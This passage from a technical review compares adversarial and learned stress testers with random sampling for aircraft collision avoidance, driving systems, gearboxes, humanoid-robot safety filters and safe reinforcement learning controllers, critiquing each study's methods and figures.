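The experiments in *Adaptive Stress Testing* used a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilot carries out the first instruction after a five-second delay, so ACAS X does not change the commands itself as a safety filter does. A near collision was defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The tester controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

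Tree search and random sampling started from the same 100 encounters and ran on the same laptop under the same time limits, which included the search's own computation. Random sampling found no near collisions at any time limit, while tree search found more as the limit rose. In the main experiment, with 2,000 search iterations per encounter, tree search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters.

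However, the random tester could vary only the pilots' behaviour, not the starting positions. The article also cites studies of a later prototype that sampled millions of different encounters. In the two largest sets, between 1.7 and 3.6 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near collision. At the lower rate, 200,000 simulations (2,000 for each of the 100 encounters) would produce about 35 near collisions if each began from a new starting position. The settings differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that fixing the starting positions partly explains why random sampling found nothing.

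A second experiment searched for encounters that one system handled badly and another handled well. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 39 when the roles were reversed. ACAS X also did better in large random samples, with between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. The search can't provide such an estimate because it is designed to find bad cases. It did find encounters that engineers could examine, including some where ACAS X waited longer than TCAS to warn the pilots and left them too little time.

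### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* compared two learned testers, deep reinforcement learning and tree search, without a random baseline. The set-up was much like Koren and Kochenderfer's crosswalk test, with a car that ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. The paper concludes that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search.

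That conclusion depends on an unusual way of counting. The researchers averaged the steps that tree search needed over 100 runs, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the steps needed to be confident in the result. The table also gives the single-run average.

| Scenario | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, one run | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
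| Pedestrian 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16 million | 1 million |

In the 4 m scenario, the claim fails even on the reported figures, since 0.8 million is 43% of 1.85 million. For a single run, tree search needed about a fortieth as many steps as deep reinforcement learning. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because the tree search count ends at the first collision, while the deep reinforcement learning count covers training until the adversary converged. Deep reinforcement learning did find a more likely collision than tree search in all three scenarios.

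The 4 m scenario is also where a random baseline would have been most informative. A pedestrian who kept walking at a steady pace would collide with the car, so random sampling would probably have found a collision within a few episodes.

### Breaking a gearbox's requirements

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The adversary controlled the throttle and brake and tried to make the car violate nine temporal-logic requirements. Its reward at each step was e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness, a measure of how far the car is from violating the requirement. The total reward therefore depended mostly on the moments when the car came closest to a violation.

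The study compared two learning algorithms, A3C and double DQN, with two standard optimisers that choose a whole sequence of inputs before each episode. Each method had 20 attempts to violate each requirement, with up to 200 episodes per attempt. The learning algorithms started each attempt untrained, so their training counted towards the 200 episodes. For six of the nine requirements, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the median number of episodes to a violation, counting a failed attempt as 200.

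| Requirement | A3C | Double DQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps to a speed limit | 125 (65%) | 63 (100%) | 200 (0%) | 200 (0%) |
| Engine never runs fast for 20 s outside fourth gear | 46 (95%) | 12 (100%) | 200 (15%) | 200 (5%) |
| Low engine speed at first means low road speed later | 3.5 (100%) | 3.5 (100%) | 160.5 (70%) | 119 (50%) |
| Speed never stays within a given range for 25 s | 72 (80%) | 52 (95%) | 83 (90%) | 21 (75%) |
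| First gear, once engaged, holds for a second | 67.5 (75%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 26.5 (85%) |
| Every gear, once engaged, holds for a second | 1 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

Learning helped most where the adversary had to keep the speed or the engine in a particular condition over time. Learning did worse on the first-gear requirement. Akazaki and colleagues suggest this is because gears change in discrete steps, which give the learner little guidance. Double DQN also tended to choose extreme inputs, which do not break that requirement.

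The study had no random baseline. Three of the four methods typically broke the bottom row's requirement in their first episode, before they could have learned anything, so random inputs would probably have done as well. Akazaki and colleagues tried up to three time steps for each method and reported the best one, and the budget does not include the other attempts.

### Predicting which starts will fail

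Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared their method with random sampling and reported the largest advantage of any study here. Their adversary chooses only the starting conditions. In one test it picks the shape of the track for a simulated racing car, and in the other it picks the starting pose of a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing.

The humanoid fell in about one episode in 110,000, far too rarely for a network to learn from its falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from the controller's training, when earlier, weaker versions fell more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this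 until the humanoid falls. For the car, it draws 1,000 tracks at a time.

| Median over five controllers | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to a failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

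The median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the method was still 27 times faster than random sampling for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Neither comparison includes the episodes that the predictor learned from, which were the last 150,000 of the car's training and the last 200,000 of the humanoid's. A developer who already has these records would not need to run the episodes again. An outside tester would, and in both cases that would take more episodes than finding a failure by random sampling. The method also depends on the weaker versions failing in the same ways as the final one.

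A simpler way to use the same records on the humanoid was to rerun the poses that had caused falls in training, starting with the most recent. This found a fall after a median of 10,000 episodes, 11 times sooner than random sampling. But with one of the five controllers, none of those poses caused a fall any more.

The predictor can also help estimate the failure probability faster, through *importance sampling*. Suppose that 1% of roads are icy and that a car crashes on a tenth of the icy roads and on no others. The true failure probability is 0.1%, so 1,000 random episodes contain one crash on average, too few for a reliable estimate. If the tester makes half of the roads icy, 1,000 episodes contain about 50 crashes. Ice is now 50 times as common as on real roads, so each crash counts as 1/50. The estimate is 50 × (1/50) / 1,000, or 0.1% as before, but it is now based on about 50 crashes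 instead of one.

Each failure has the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the ordinary probability of the starting condition x and Q(x) is the probability that the tester chooses it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best choice makes Q(x) proportional to P(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. Without the square root, the tester would choose moderately dangerous starting conditions too rarely, and the few failures found there would have very large weights. Because f is unknown, the program uses the network's prediction of it.

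Estimating the racing car's failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 episodes with this method and 11,000 with random sampling. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 and 510,000. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they had measured the true rates separately, using 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

The estimate is correct on average if the tester gives every failing start some chance of selection. But if the network predicts almost no risk for a whole class of dangerous starts, the tester will rarely select them, and most estimates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. An adversary that has converged on a single attack cannot provide this kind of estimate, because the weights correct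 the estimate only if the tester can sample every kind of failure.

They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller. By the end of the random test, 36 versions had never failed, so the test could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have worked either.

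### An advantage that disappeared

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand reported that MORLOT, a tester that combines reinforcement learning with a search over several requirements, found violations of more safety requirements than random testing did. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with twice as many runs and found no advantage over random testing.

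The tested system was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car through a town. At every step, the tester makes one of 17 small changes, such as slightly increasing the throttle of the car in front, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog. It tries to make the car violate six requirements: stay in its lane, don't hit the car in front, don't hit the pedestrian, don't hit fixed objects, arrive in time, and obey the traffic rules. Each method had 20 runs on each of three routes, and each run lasted four hours, including the learning.

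MORLOT's original advantage over the random tester came from how the software counted collisions. An initially undocumented setting determined whether the program used the simulator's collision sensors. By default, the program recorded a collision for the random tester only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. In most collisions the sensors fired while that distance was still slightly above zero, so the program missed them. When MORLOT was running, the program set the distance to zero whenever a sensor fired, so the same crash could count for MORLOT but not for the random tester.

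Giamattei and colleagues ran the random tester both ways. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, the results matched those of the original study. With them, MORLOT and random testing were statistically indistinguishable in how many requirements they broke and how quickly.

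MORLOT had learned very little. It stores the value of each action in a table with one row per state. A state consists of 19 numbers, such as positions and speeds, recorded at full precision, so two states that differ only in the last decimal place get separate rows. The number of rows grew almost as fast as the number of steps, which means MORLOT hardly ever encountered the same state twice.

MORLOT's choice of target made this worse. It works on whichever unbroken requirement currently gives the highest reward. After breaking the easy ones, it usually turned to making the car hit a fixed object and spent the rest of its time on that. The reward for this target is high because the car often passes close to fixed objects, but neither tester ever caused such a collision.

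### A redesigned agent

Giamattei and colleagues then built a new tester with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table. Similar states produce similar estimates, so the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They also gave it a single target, a collision with the car in front. The budget was again 20 four-hour runs on each route, including the time spent learning.

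On the straight and right-turn routes, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing, and the differences were statistically significant. On the straight route, it also caused its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left-turn route, it did significantly worse than random testing.

The old table-based method again did no better than random sampling when given the same single target, so the improvement came from the neural network rather than the simpler goal.

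The left-turn result has two causes, the reward and the route. At each step the agent receives 1 divided by the distance between the cars, and it receives a million for a collision. Collisions are rare, so the agent learned mainly from the distance and steered the front car back towards the tested one. This manoeuvre also led to collisions on the right-turn route, but on the left-turn route it only brought the cars closer together, leaving the agent stuck at near misses, as some other adversaries have been.

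The random tester benefited from the road layout. Only four of its 17 actions steer the front car or change its throttle, and their effects tend to cancel out, so the front car drove more or less straight ahead. On the left-turn route, this took it into an obstacle at the start of the bend. It stopped with its tail still in the lane, and the tested car ran into the tail. On a different bend, the random tester might have found very little.

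In nearly all the collisions, with either tester, TransFuser failed to avoid a car that had stopped partly in its lane, so twice as many collisions did not mean twice as many faults. Giamattei and colleagues had also picked the new agent's target after the first experiment showed that it was difficult but possible on all three routes. The result is good evidence that a learned tester can beat random sampling under equal conditions, but not that it usually will.

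### Random testing against five fuzzers

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each, with five random seeds, on three learned controllers. The fuzzers include CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and a quality-diversity method by Mazouni and colleagues. None of them trains an adversary that acts during an episode. A crash counted only if a second, more reliable controller could handle the same scenario, which excludes many impossible scenarios.

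| Tester | Car climbing a hill | Two-legged walker | Driving in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 of 626,885 | 8,026 of 444,764 | 157 of 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 of 446,376 | 11,945 of 359,301 | 291 of 1,909 |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 of 453,012 | 7,330 of 131,919 | 195 of 2,175 |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 | 1,050 of 100,906 | 188 of 2,380 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 | 1,000 of 87,379 | 140 of 2,217 |
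| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 | 97 of 7,413 | 77 of 2,067 |

Each cell gives the average number of crashes and the number of tests run. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it spends no time choosing the next test. On the walker, 5.6% of the quality-diversity tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% of the random ones, but random testing found more crashes overall because it ran more than three times as many tests. With a slower simulator, quality-diversity would have found more.

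The driving simulator is so slow that every method ran only about 2,000 tests in 12 hours, so the fuzzers' own computation hardly mattered, and random testing dropped to fourth place. But the fuzzers' results there varied a lot between seeds. The quality-diversity method found 38 more crashes than random testing on average, but with a standard deviation of 68% over five runs, that lead could easily be due to chance. MDPFuzz's lead is larger but also uncertain.

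He and colleagues found that CureFuzz outperformed MDPFuzz, but in Kang and colleagues' tests MDPFuzz found more crashes on all three tasks. Kang and colleagues used a newer version of MDPFuzz, which may account for much of the change. CureFuzz also found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of its five runs on the walker, the same as its number of starting inputs, so its way of choosing inputs may have capped the total.

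### A language model as the tester

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model for the search. The prompt contains the requirement in temporal logic and the names and ranges of the inputs. For each of up to ten earlier attempts, it also gives the robustness, the output over time, and the moment at which the system came closest to a violation. The model returns a complete set of inputs for the next simulation, so it does not react during the run.

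They tested it on 21 requirements from a yearly competition for falsification tools, with ten runs for each. The table compares it with uniform random sampling and the best tool in the competition on six of the requirements, using the average number of simulations in successful runs.

| Requirement | Random | Language model | Best competition tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed stays below a limit for 20 s | never | 1.0 | 4.8 |
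| Gearbox: engine speed stays below a limit | 7.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Gearbox: low engine speed means low road speed | 74.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Gearbox: one of the gear-change rules | 932 (3 of 10 runs) | never | 2.4 |
| Neural-network controller | 38.6 | 97 (1 of 10 runs) | 2.0 |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | never | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The language model came first, or tied for first, on 14 of the 21 requirements. Random sampling broke 12 of the 21 in all ten runs, so more than half of this standard benchmark does not require a clever search. The language model had at most 100 simulations, while the other methods had up to 1,500. The smaller budget could explain its failure on the gear-change rule, where random sampling needed over 900 simulations, but not its failure on the neural-network controller, which random sampling usually broke within 100.

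Uniform sampling almost never breaks the speed limit, because it chooses ten input values independently and a violation requires almost full throttle and no braking for most of the 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout produces a speed of 120.2, just above the limit of 120, while easing off after about 17 seconds gives 119.6. A language model can use information about what a throttle does to propose the right inputs at once. A smaller model needed 1.4 simulations on average when the researchers gave it the input names and the requirement. With only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25 on average and failed in one run.

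The F-16 system is the closest of these to a safety filter. Random sampling produced no violation in 15,000 simulations, assuming every run used its full budget, which puts the failure rate under uniform sampling below 0.02% with 95% confidence. The language model found a violation on its first attempt in every run. Both results can be correct, because random sampling measures how much of the input range leads to failure, and the language model's first attempts fell in the small part that does.

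A language model can need fewer simulations than random sampling and still take longer. On the gearbox, the main model, GPT-5 mini, took about 82 seconds per attempt and needed 3.3 attempts to break the rule about low engine speed, for a total of about four and a half minutes. Random sampling would be faster if each simulation took less than about 3.6 seconds. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and the more capable models in this study usually needed fewer attempts, so newer models may do better on the harder requirements.

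### Spreading the cost over several versions

Using one adversary to test several versions of a system, as Qin and colleagues propose, also reduces the training needed per test. In their work on ships, Sitorus and colleagues found that their trained adversary remained effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system and improved with further training. They built the simulation from interchangeable parts, so a tester can swap in a new version of the system without rebuilding the rest.

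Their adversary remembers earlier observations because a supplier's software may not reveal its full internal state. They compare it with adversaries that have no memory, which can show how much the memory helps but not how much testing effort training saves over random sampling. To measure that saving, a tester would have to run the already trained adversary and a random tester on each new version of the software, with the same budget for both and a share of the original training counting toward the adversary's budget.

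## What tests of safety-filtered systems have found

The ideal test would train an adversary by reinforcement learning against a finished, frozen filter, and give a random tester the same disturbances and the same total amount of simulation, including what the adversary used in training. No published study appears to have done all of this. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by testing their finished gameplay filter with both random forces and an adversary trained against it. They compared how much damage each tester did, but not how much simulation each needed to find a failure.

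The other evidence is less direct. Some studies tested real filters without a learned adversary, and others used learned attacks on controllers that had no filter.

### An extra errand for a humanoid robot

Bao and colleagues tested seven filters on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using a simulation testbed called SPARK. The robot has to move its hand from one point to another, and the adversary adds a stop on the way without pushing the robot or tampering with its sensors. The attack counts only if the robot can complete the original task without the stop and can reach the stop safely, but then fails between the stop and the original destination.

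The adversary chooses three coordinates before the run and then does nothing, so reinforcement learning would add little. Bao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method instead. It draws a batch of stops from a bell curve, simulates them, refits the curve around the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. Collisions score highest, followed by deadlocks, in which the robot never reaches its destination.

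All seven filters use a *safety index* φ, which is positive when the robot is too close to an obstacle or approaching it too fast. Its sign is the opposite of a barrier function's. The filters differ in how fast they require φ to fall. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) requires a fixed rate once φ is positive. The CBF filter always requires a rate that scales with φ, while a related method applies the same rule only once φ reaches zero. The other four filters are versions of these three that may relax the requirement when it can't be met.

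### Responses that are too weak or impossible

A filter of this kind can fail because its response is too weak for the speed of approach, or because it requires more than the motors can deliver. The cart can show both. Suppose its index is φ = 0.5 − d + 2v, and a change of task has left it 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, where φ is already 1.5. An SSA filter now requires φ to fall at a rate of at least η. Since φ changes at v − 2b, where b is the braking, the filter requires

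b ≥ (v + η)/2

The outcomes below assume that the cart never brakes harder than this.

| Required rate η (m/s) | Initial braking required (m/s²) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.55 | hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | stops 0.11 m from the wall |
| 6 | 4.5 | no solution, since the brakes supply only 4 |

With η at 0.1, the index φ falls as required throughout the cart's approach to the wall, but the cart still crashes. φ combines distance and speed, so slowing down can lower it even as the cart gets closer to the wall. With η at 6, the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart in 1.1 m. Whether the cart crashes then depends on the rule the designer provided for when there is no solution.

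Any rate η between about 0.17 and 5 works here. But if the brakes supplied only 1.6 m/s², only rates between 0.17 and 0.2 would work, and with slightly weaker brakes, none would. A designer who raises η after seeing a collision may therefore create infeasible programs elsewhere.

A safety filter's control over a humanoid's distance from an obstacle depends on which part of the body is nearest, and that part can change as the robot moves. In one attack on SSA, the arm moved too fast for the configured rate. Bao and colleagues stopped the attack from working by raising the rate, but it worked again when they raised the rate too far. At a rate of 20, the nearest point switched between parts of the arm, such as the wrist and elbow, and the robot sometimes couldn't move the nearest part away as fast as the filter required. Relaxing this requirement gives the program a solution, but the response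 may then be too weak.

These failures show flaws in the filters, because the robot received valid commands and true measurements, and nothing disturbed it. A barrier that was valid for the robot's actual motors would always have permitted at least one command and kept the robot in its safe set.

A correctly computed safe set already takes the future into account, as in Wang and colleagues' collision-free car trials, so Bao and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that an adversary can always trap a filter that looks only at the current state. But a humanoid has too many joints to compute such a set on a grid, so in practice the filters use hand-designed indices with fixed settings.

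### Random search found a failure every time

Bao and colleagues first looked for any failure in scenes with a single obstacle. They searched for the stop and the obstacle's position together and found a failure for each of the seven filters. Because they placed the obstacle where it would cause trouble, the result doesn't show how common such failures are. The robot may also have had little clearance in the original tasks, between 0.2 and 2.7 mm if the printed units are right.

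The researchers then reproduced one attack per filter on a real G1, using only its upper body and fixed obstacles, and saw the same kind of failure as in simulation each time. This makes it unlikely that simulator errors caused the failures, although seven selected cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

The comparison with random search used more complex scenes from the testbed. Each search had 125 simulation trials per scenario, which took about an hour on average.

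| Search | Scenarios with a failure | Trials that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 of 40 | 35.2% |
| Random, starting near obstacles | 40 of 40 | 35.0% |
| Guided | 40 of 40 | 65.5% |
| Guided, starting near obstacles | 38 of 40 | 60.1% |

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text describes 35 scenarios, five for each filter, but the table lists 40, and the percentages fit 40 (1,760 failures in 40 × 125 random trials is 35.2%). The abstract says the guided search found three times as many attacks as the baseline, but the measured ratio is 3,277 to 1,760, or 1.86.

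Bao and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a planted stop consistently caused a failure, so every scenario in the set was already known to be vulnerable. The 40 out of 40 result therefore doesn't mean that most scenarios are vulnerable, and the researchers say they don't know how many are. They also count deadlocks as failures and don't report collisions separately, so the 65.5% figure is not a collision rate.

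The guided search adds little for an engineer who wants to know whether a scenario has any failure, because random search, at a success rate of 35%, finds one in about three trials on average. The guided search is better at finding many failures, but these may be versions of the same one. In the one run the paper illustrates, the search quickly moved to the gap between two obstacles and found 21 attacks. Only 17% of the trials in that run succeeded, so the scenarios must vary a lot in difficulty.

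Starting the guided search near obstacles made it miss failures in two scenarios where random search found them. This is plausibly because the guided search narrowed the bell curve it sampled from around the wrong region before it had seen any failures, which random search can't do.

### Crowding, noise and delay

Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, used the same testbed and robot, with one whole-body task among fixed obstacles. They made the conditions harder in preset increments and counted the simulation steps during which the robot overlapped an obstacle. Despite the title, they had no adversary that learned or searched.

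The table shows the effect of adding obstacles. The potential-field and sliding-mode methods are older and simpler than the others. The first pushes the robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it, and the second reacts when the robot reaches the boundary of a constraint.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
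| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

With five obstacles, four of the five filters look perfect, so that test alone couldn't rank those four. The CBF filter did best with 15 obstacles and the sliding-mode filter with 30. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, more likely because of the particular layouts than because crowding helped. Full runs often took several hours per random seed, so Ghosh and colleagues did few of them. One long contact counts as many collision steps, so the step counts don't measure the number of separate collisions.

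In the sensor tests, Ghosh and colleagues altered only the distances that the filter received, not the simulated world. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, or delayed the data by up to ten simulation steps. Noise sharply increased the potential-field method's collisions at low and medium levels, while the CBF filter's collisions changed relatively little. Under delay, however, the potential-field method had the fewest collision steps, and SSA had the most at the longest delay. A filter that tolerates noisy readings may therefore still handle delayed ones badly, though Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary.

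In the crowding test, the filter knew where every obstacle was, so a collision from a safe start points to a problem with the filter, its settings or its model of the robot. Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution", which suggests the filter's optimization problem was sometimes infeasible, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't count these messages or match them to the collisions. In the sensor tests, noise and delay violated the assumption that the filter knows the true state, so the collisions they caused don't refute its guarantee.

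### Controllers trained to be safe

*Safe reinforcement learning* usually means training a controller to earn reward while keeping a second score, the *cost* of violations, below a limit. This produces a single policy with nothing to check its commands at runtime. The policy is trained to be safe on average in training conditions, so an attack that makes it unsafe is not direct evidence about filters.

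A policy trained behind a safety filter may still depend on it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies learned to reach a goal among obstacles, and a barrier filter corrected some policies' commands during training. Policies protected only by the filter during training did much worse when it was removed, while those also rewarded for respecting the barrier condition could still reach the goal without the filter. A test with the filter running therefore can't establish that the policy is safe alone.

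Attacks on safe controllers usually add a small error to each sensor reading. Liu et al., in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, showed that attacks designed to reduce ordinary controllers' reward are not always effective against safe ones. They proposed choosing errors that maximise either the cost assigned to safety violations or the controller's own reward. The second method can make a controller that is rewarded for moving faster break a speed limit, and monitoring its reward will not reveal the problem.

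Later attacks need less information. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) trained adversarial models on the reverse of the safety rule, written in temporal logic, and reported more violations than with attacks on reward. Their attacker has to know the rule, but in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) inferred its thresholds from recorded runs. They added errors only when the system was close to a violation.

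*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison with random errors. Its attacker has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and can practise in a similar environment, but can't inspect the controller or send it test inputs. It uses the recordings and practice to learn a substitute controller, a model of the machine's motion and a score for unsafe-looking states, then uses all three to calculate each error. It trains the substitute with reinforcement learning, but calculates the errors by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

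The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode. Episodes last up to 300 steps, and the limit on errors is the same throughout. The figures for the attack without access are averages over 50 episodes per task, and the others are averages over 20.

| Task | No attack | Random errors | Attack without access | Attack using the controller's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
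| Car on a straight course | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone on a circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone on a straight course | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Random errors alone caused many violations, so these controllers are fragile even without an attacker. On the drone's straight course, random errors did about twice as much damage as the attack without access. The attack that used the controller's gradients did twice as much damage as random errors, so a stronger attack existed that the substitute models did not reveal. Across all tasks and error limits, however, the attack without access did more damage than every random method in 12 of 15 cases.

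The gap between the attack and random errors was much wider on a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track. The attack made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random errors of the same maximum size did so in none of five. Fan and colleagues altered the compressed description of the camera image inside the software, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing what the camera sees could have the same effect.

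They also attacked controllers that other researchers had trained to resist observation errors. For the car on a circle, adversarial training reduced the cost under random errors from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but under the attack the cost was still between 65 and 72. An engineer who tested only with random errors would have concluded that the training had largely solved the problem. Penalising the controller for changing its output when its input changes slightly worked better. One version of this method reduced the cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8. On the drone's straight course, however, the same family of methods lowered the reward without an attack, from 1,137 to 553 in the case that Fan and colleagues report.

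### Where a filter would get its readings

One of Fan and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car, had a speed filter after the neural network. The attack raised the average number of speeding steps from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode of up to 1,001 steps, while the controller's reward hardly changed. That rate is low compared with the other tasks, but the permitted errors were also much smaller and the car had no version without the filter, so the experiment can't show how much the filter helped.

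A filter's protection against such an attack depends on its sensors. If the attacker alters only the task policy's readings and the filter measures the state separately, the filter receives bad commands but true measurements. Its guarantee covers any command, so a violation would mean there is an error in the filter or its model.

If the controller and the filter both use the same altered readings, the attack breaks one of the filter's assumptions. A designer can extend the guarantee by including a bound on the error, as *GUARDIAN* (2026) does with a filter that accounts for uncertainty about the state. If the cart's range finder can read up to 0.6 m too far, the cart must brake at a reading of 5.6 m instead of 5 m. An adversary that alters the reading by at most 0.6 m then tests this guarantee, and a crash would refute it.

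### An adversary turned into a shield

Researchers have also used attacks to build shields. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani first train an adversary that controls the robot and tries to violate the safety rules as much as possible. Its critic learns to predict the extent of the safety violations that would follow each action. The shield in the finished system, AdvEx-RL, blocks an action if this prediction exceeds a threshold. A separate safety policy, trained to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, then takes over.

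AdvEx-RL was compared with seven other methods on simulated navigation tasks in which a growing share of the robot's actions was replaced with random or deliberately harmful ones. Most of the other methods performed worse as the share grew, especially when the actions were harmful. AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%, and a second score that also counts progress towards the goal stayed above 80%.

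An episode without a violation gets a safety score of 100%, and one that ends in a violation gets the percentage of its maximum length that had already passed. The average score can therefore be higher than the safe rate, which is the share of episodes without a violation. With a score of 75%, the safe rate could be anywhere from about 75% down to 0%, which is what it would be if every episode crashed three quarters of the way through.

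Rahman and colleagues checked for deadlocks, which Bao and colleagues counted as failures, and found none in 100,000 test episodes. But they trained their adversary without the shield. An adversary trained against the shielded robot could look for dangerous actions that the critic rates as safe.

### Old attacks and new ones

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, searched for attacks again after adding their shield. Their attack shifts the machine's state slightly at some point in a safe run, as a bump in the ground might, and then lets the controller continue. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of earlier results, to search for shifts that lead to a violation.

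They use the results to train a detector that recognises dangerous states and a fallback policy that takes over when the detector finds one. This shield doesn't need a model of the machine, but it has no formal guarantee. The table shows five of the 20 controllers they tested.

| Controller | Random shifts that caused a violation, no shield | Guided shifts that caused a violation, no shield | Attacks on the original controller that the shield stopped | Drop in unsafe states found by a new search |
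|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper (PPO) | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Four-legged robot (DDPG) | 0.42% | 4.43% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 aircraft | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

Without a shield, guided shifts caused violations more often than random ones for all 20 controllers. The ratio ranged from about 1.2 to several hundred, with a median of about eight. Both methods used roughly 40,000 simulations for most controllers, so the comparison is fairly even. Random shifts still caused some violations for 19 of the 20 controllers. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the random test with the shield running, so their results don't show whether a shield increases or reduces the advantage of guided search.

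The last two columns show the more important result. For the hopper, the shield stopped 97.8% of the attacks aimed at the original controller. But when the optimiser searched against the shielded hopper, it found only 28% fewer unsafe states than it had against the original. The shield had learned to handle the attacks it trained on, but many others remained. On seven of the 20 controllers, the shield reduced the unsafe states found in the new search by about half or less. It did far better on the pendulum, the aircraft and some of the four-legged robots.

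Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable. Xiong and colleagues point out that a shift can put a robot in a state from which no controller could prevent a fall, and they did not separate these cases from recoverable ones. The benchmarks for the simulated robots gave no realistic limit on the size of the shifts, so the researchers chose the size by increasing it until random shifts caused failures.

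For the pendulum, an engineer could use a grid to find exactly which states are recoverable. For a hopper or a humanoid, the engineer could restart the simulation from the shifted state and train a new controller only to stay upright. If the new controller succeeds, recovery was possible and the shield failed to achieve it. A failure wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible, because a better controller might still succeed.
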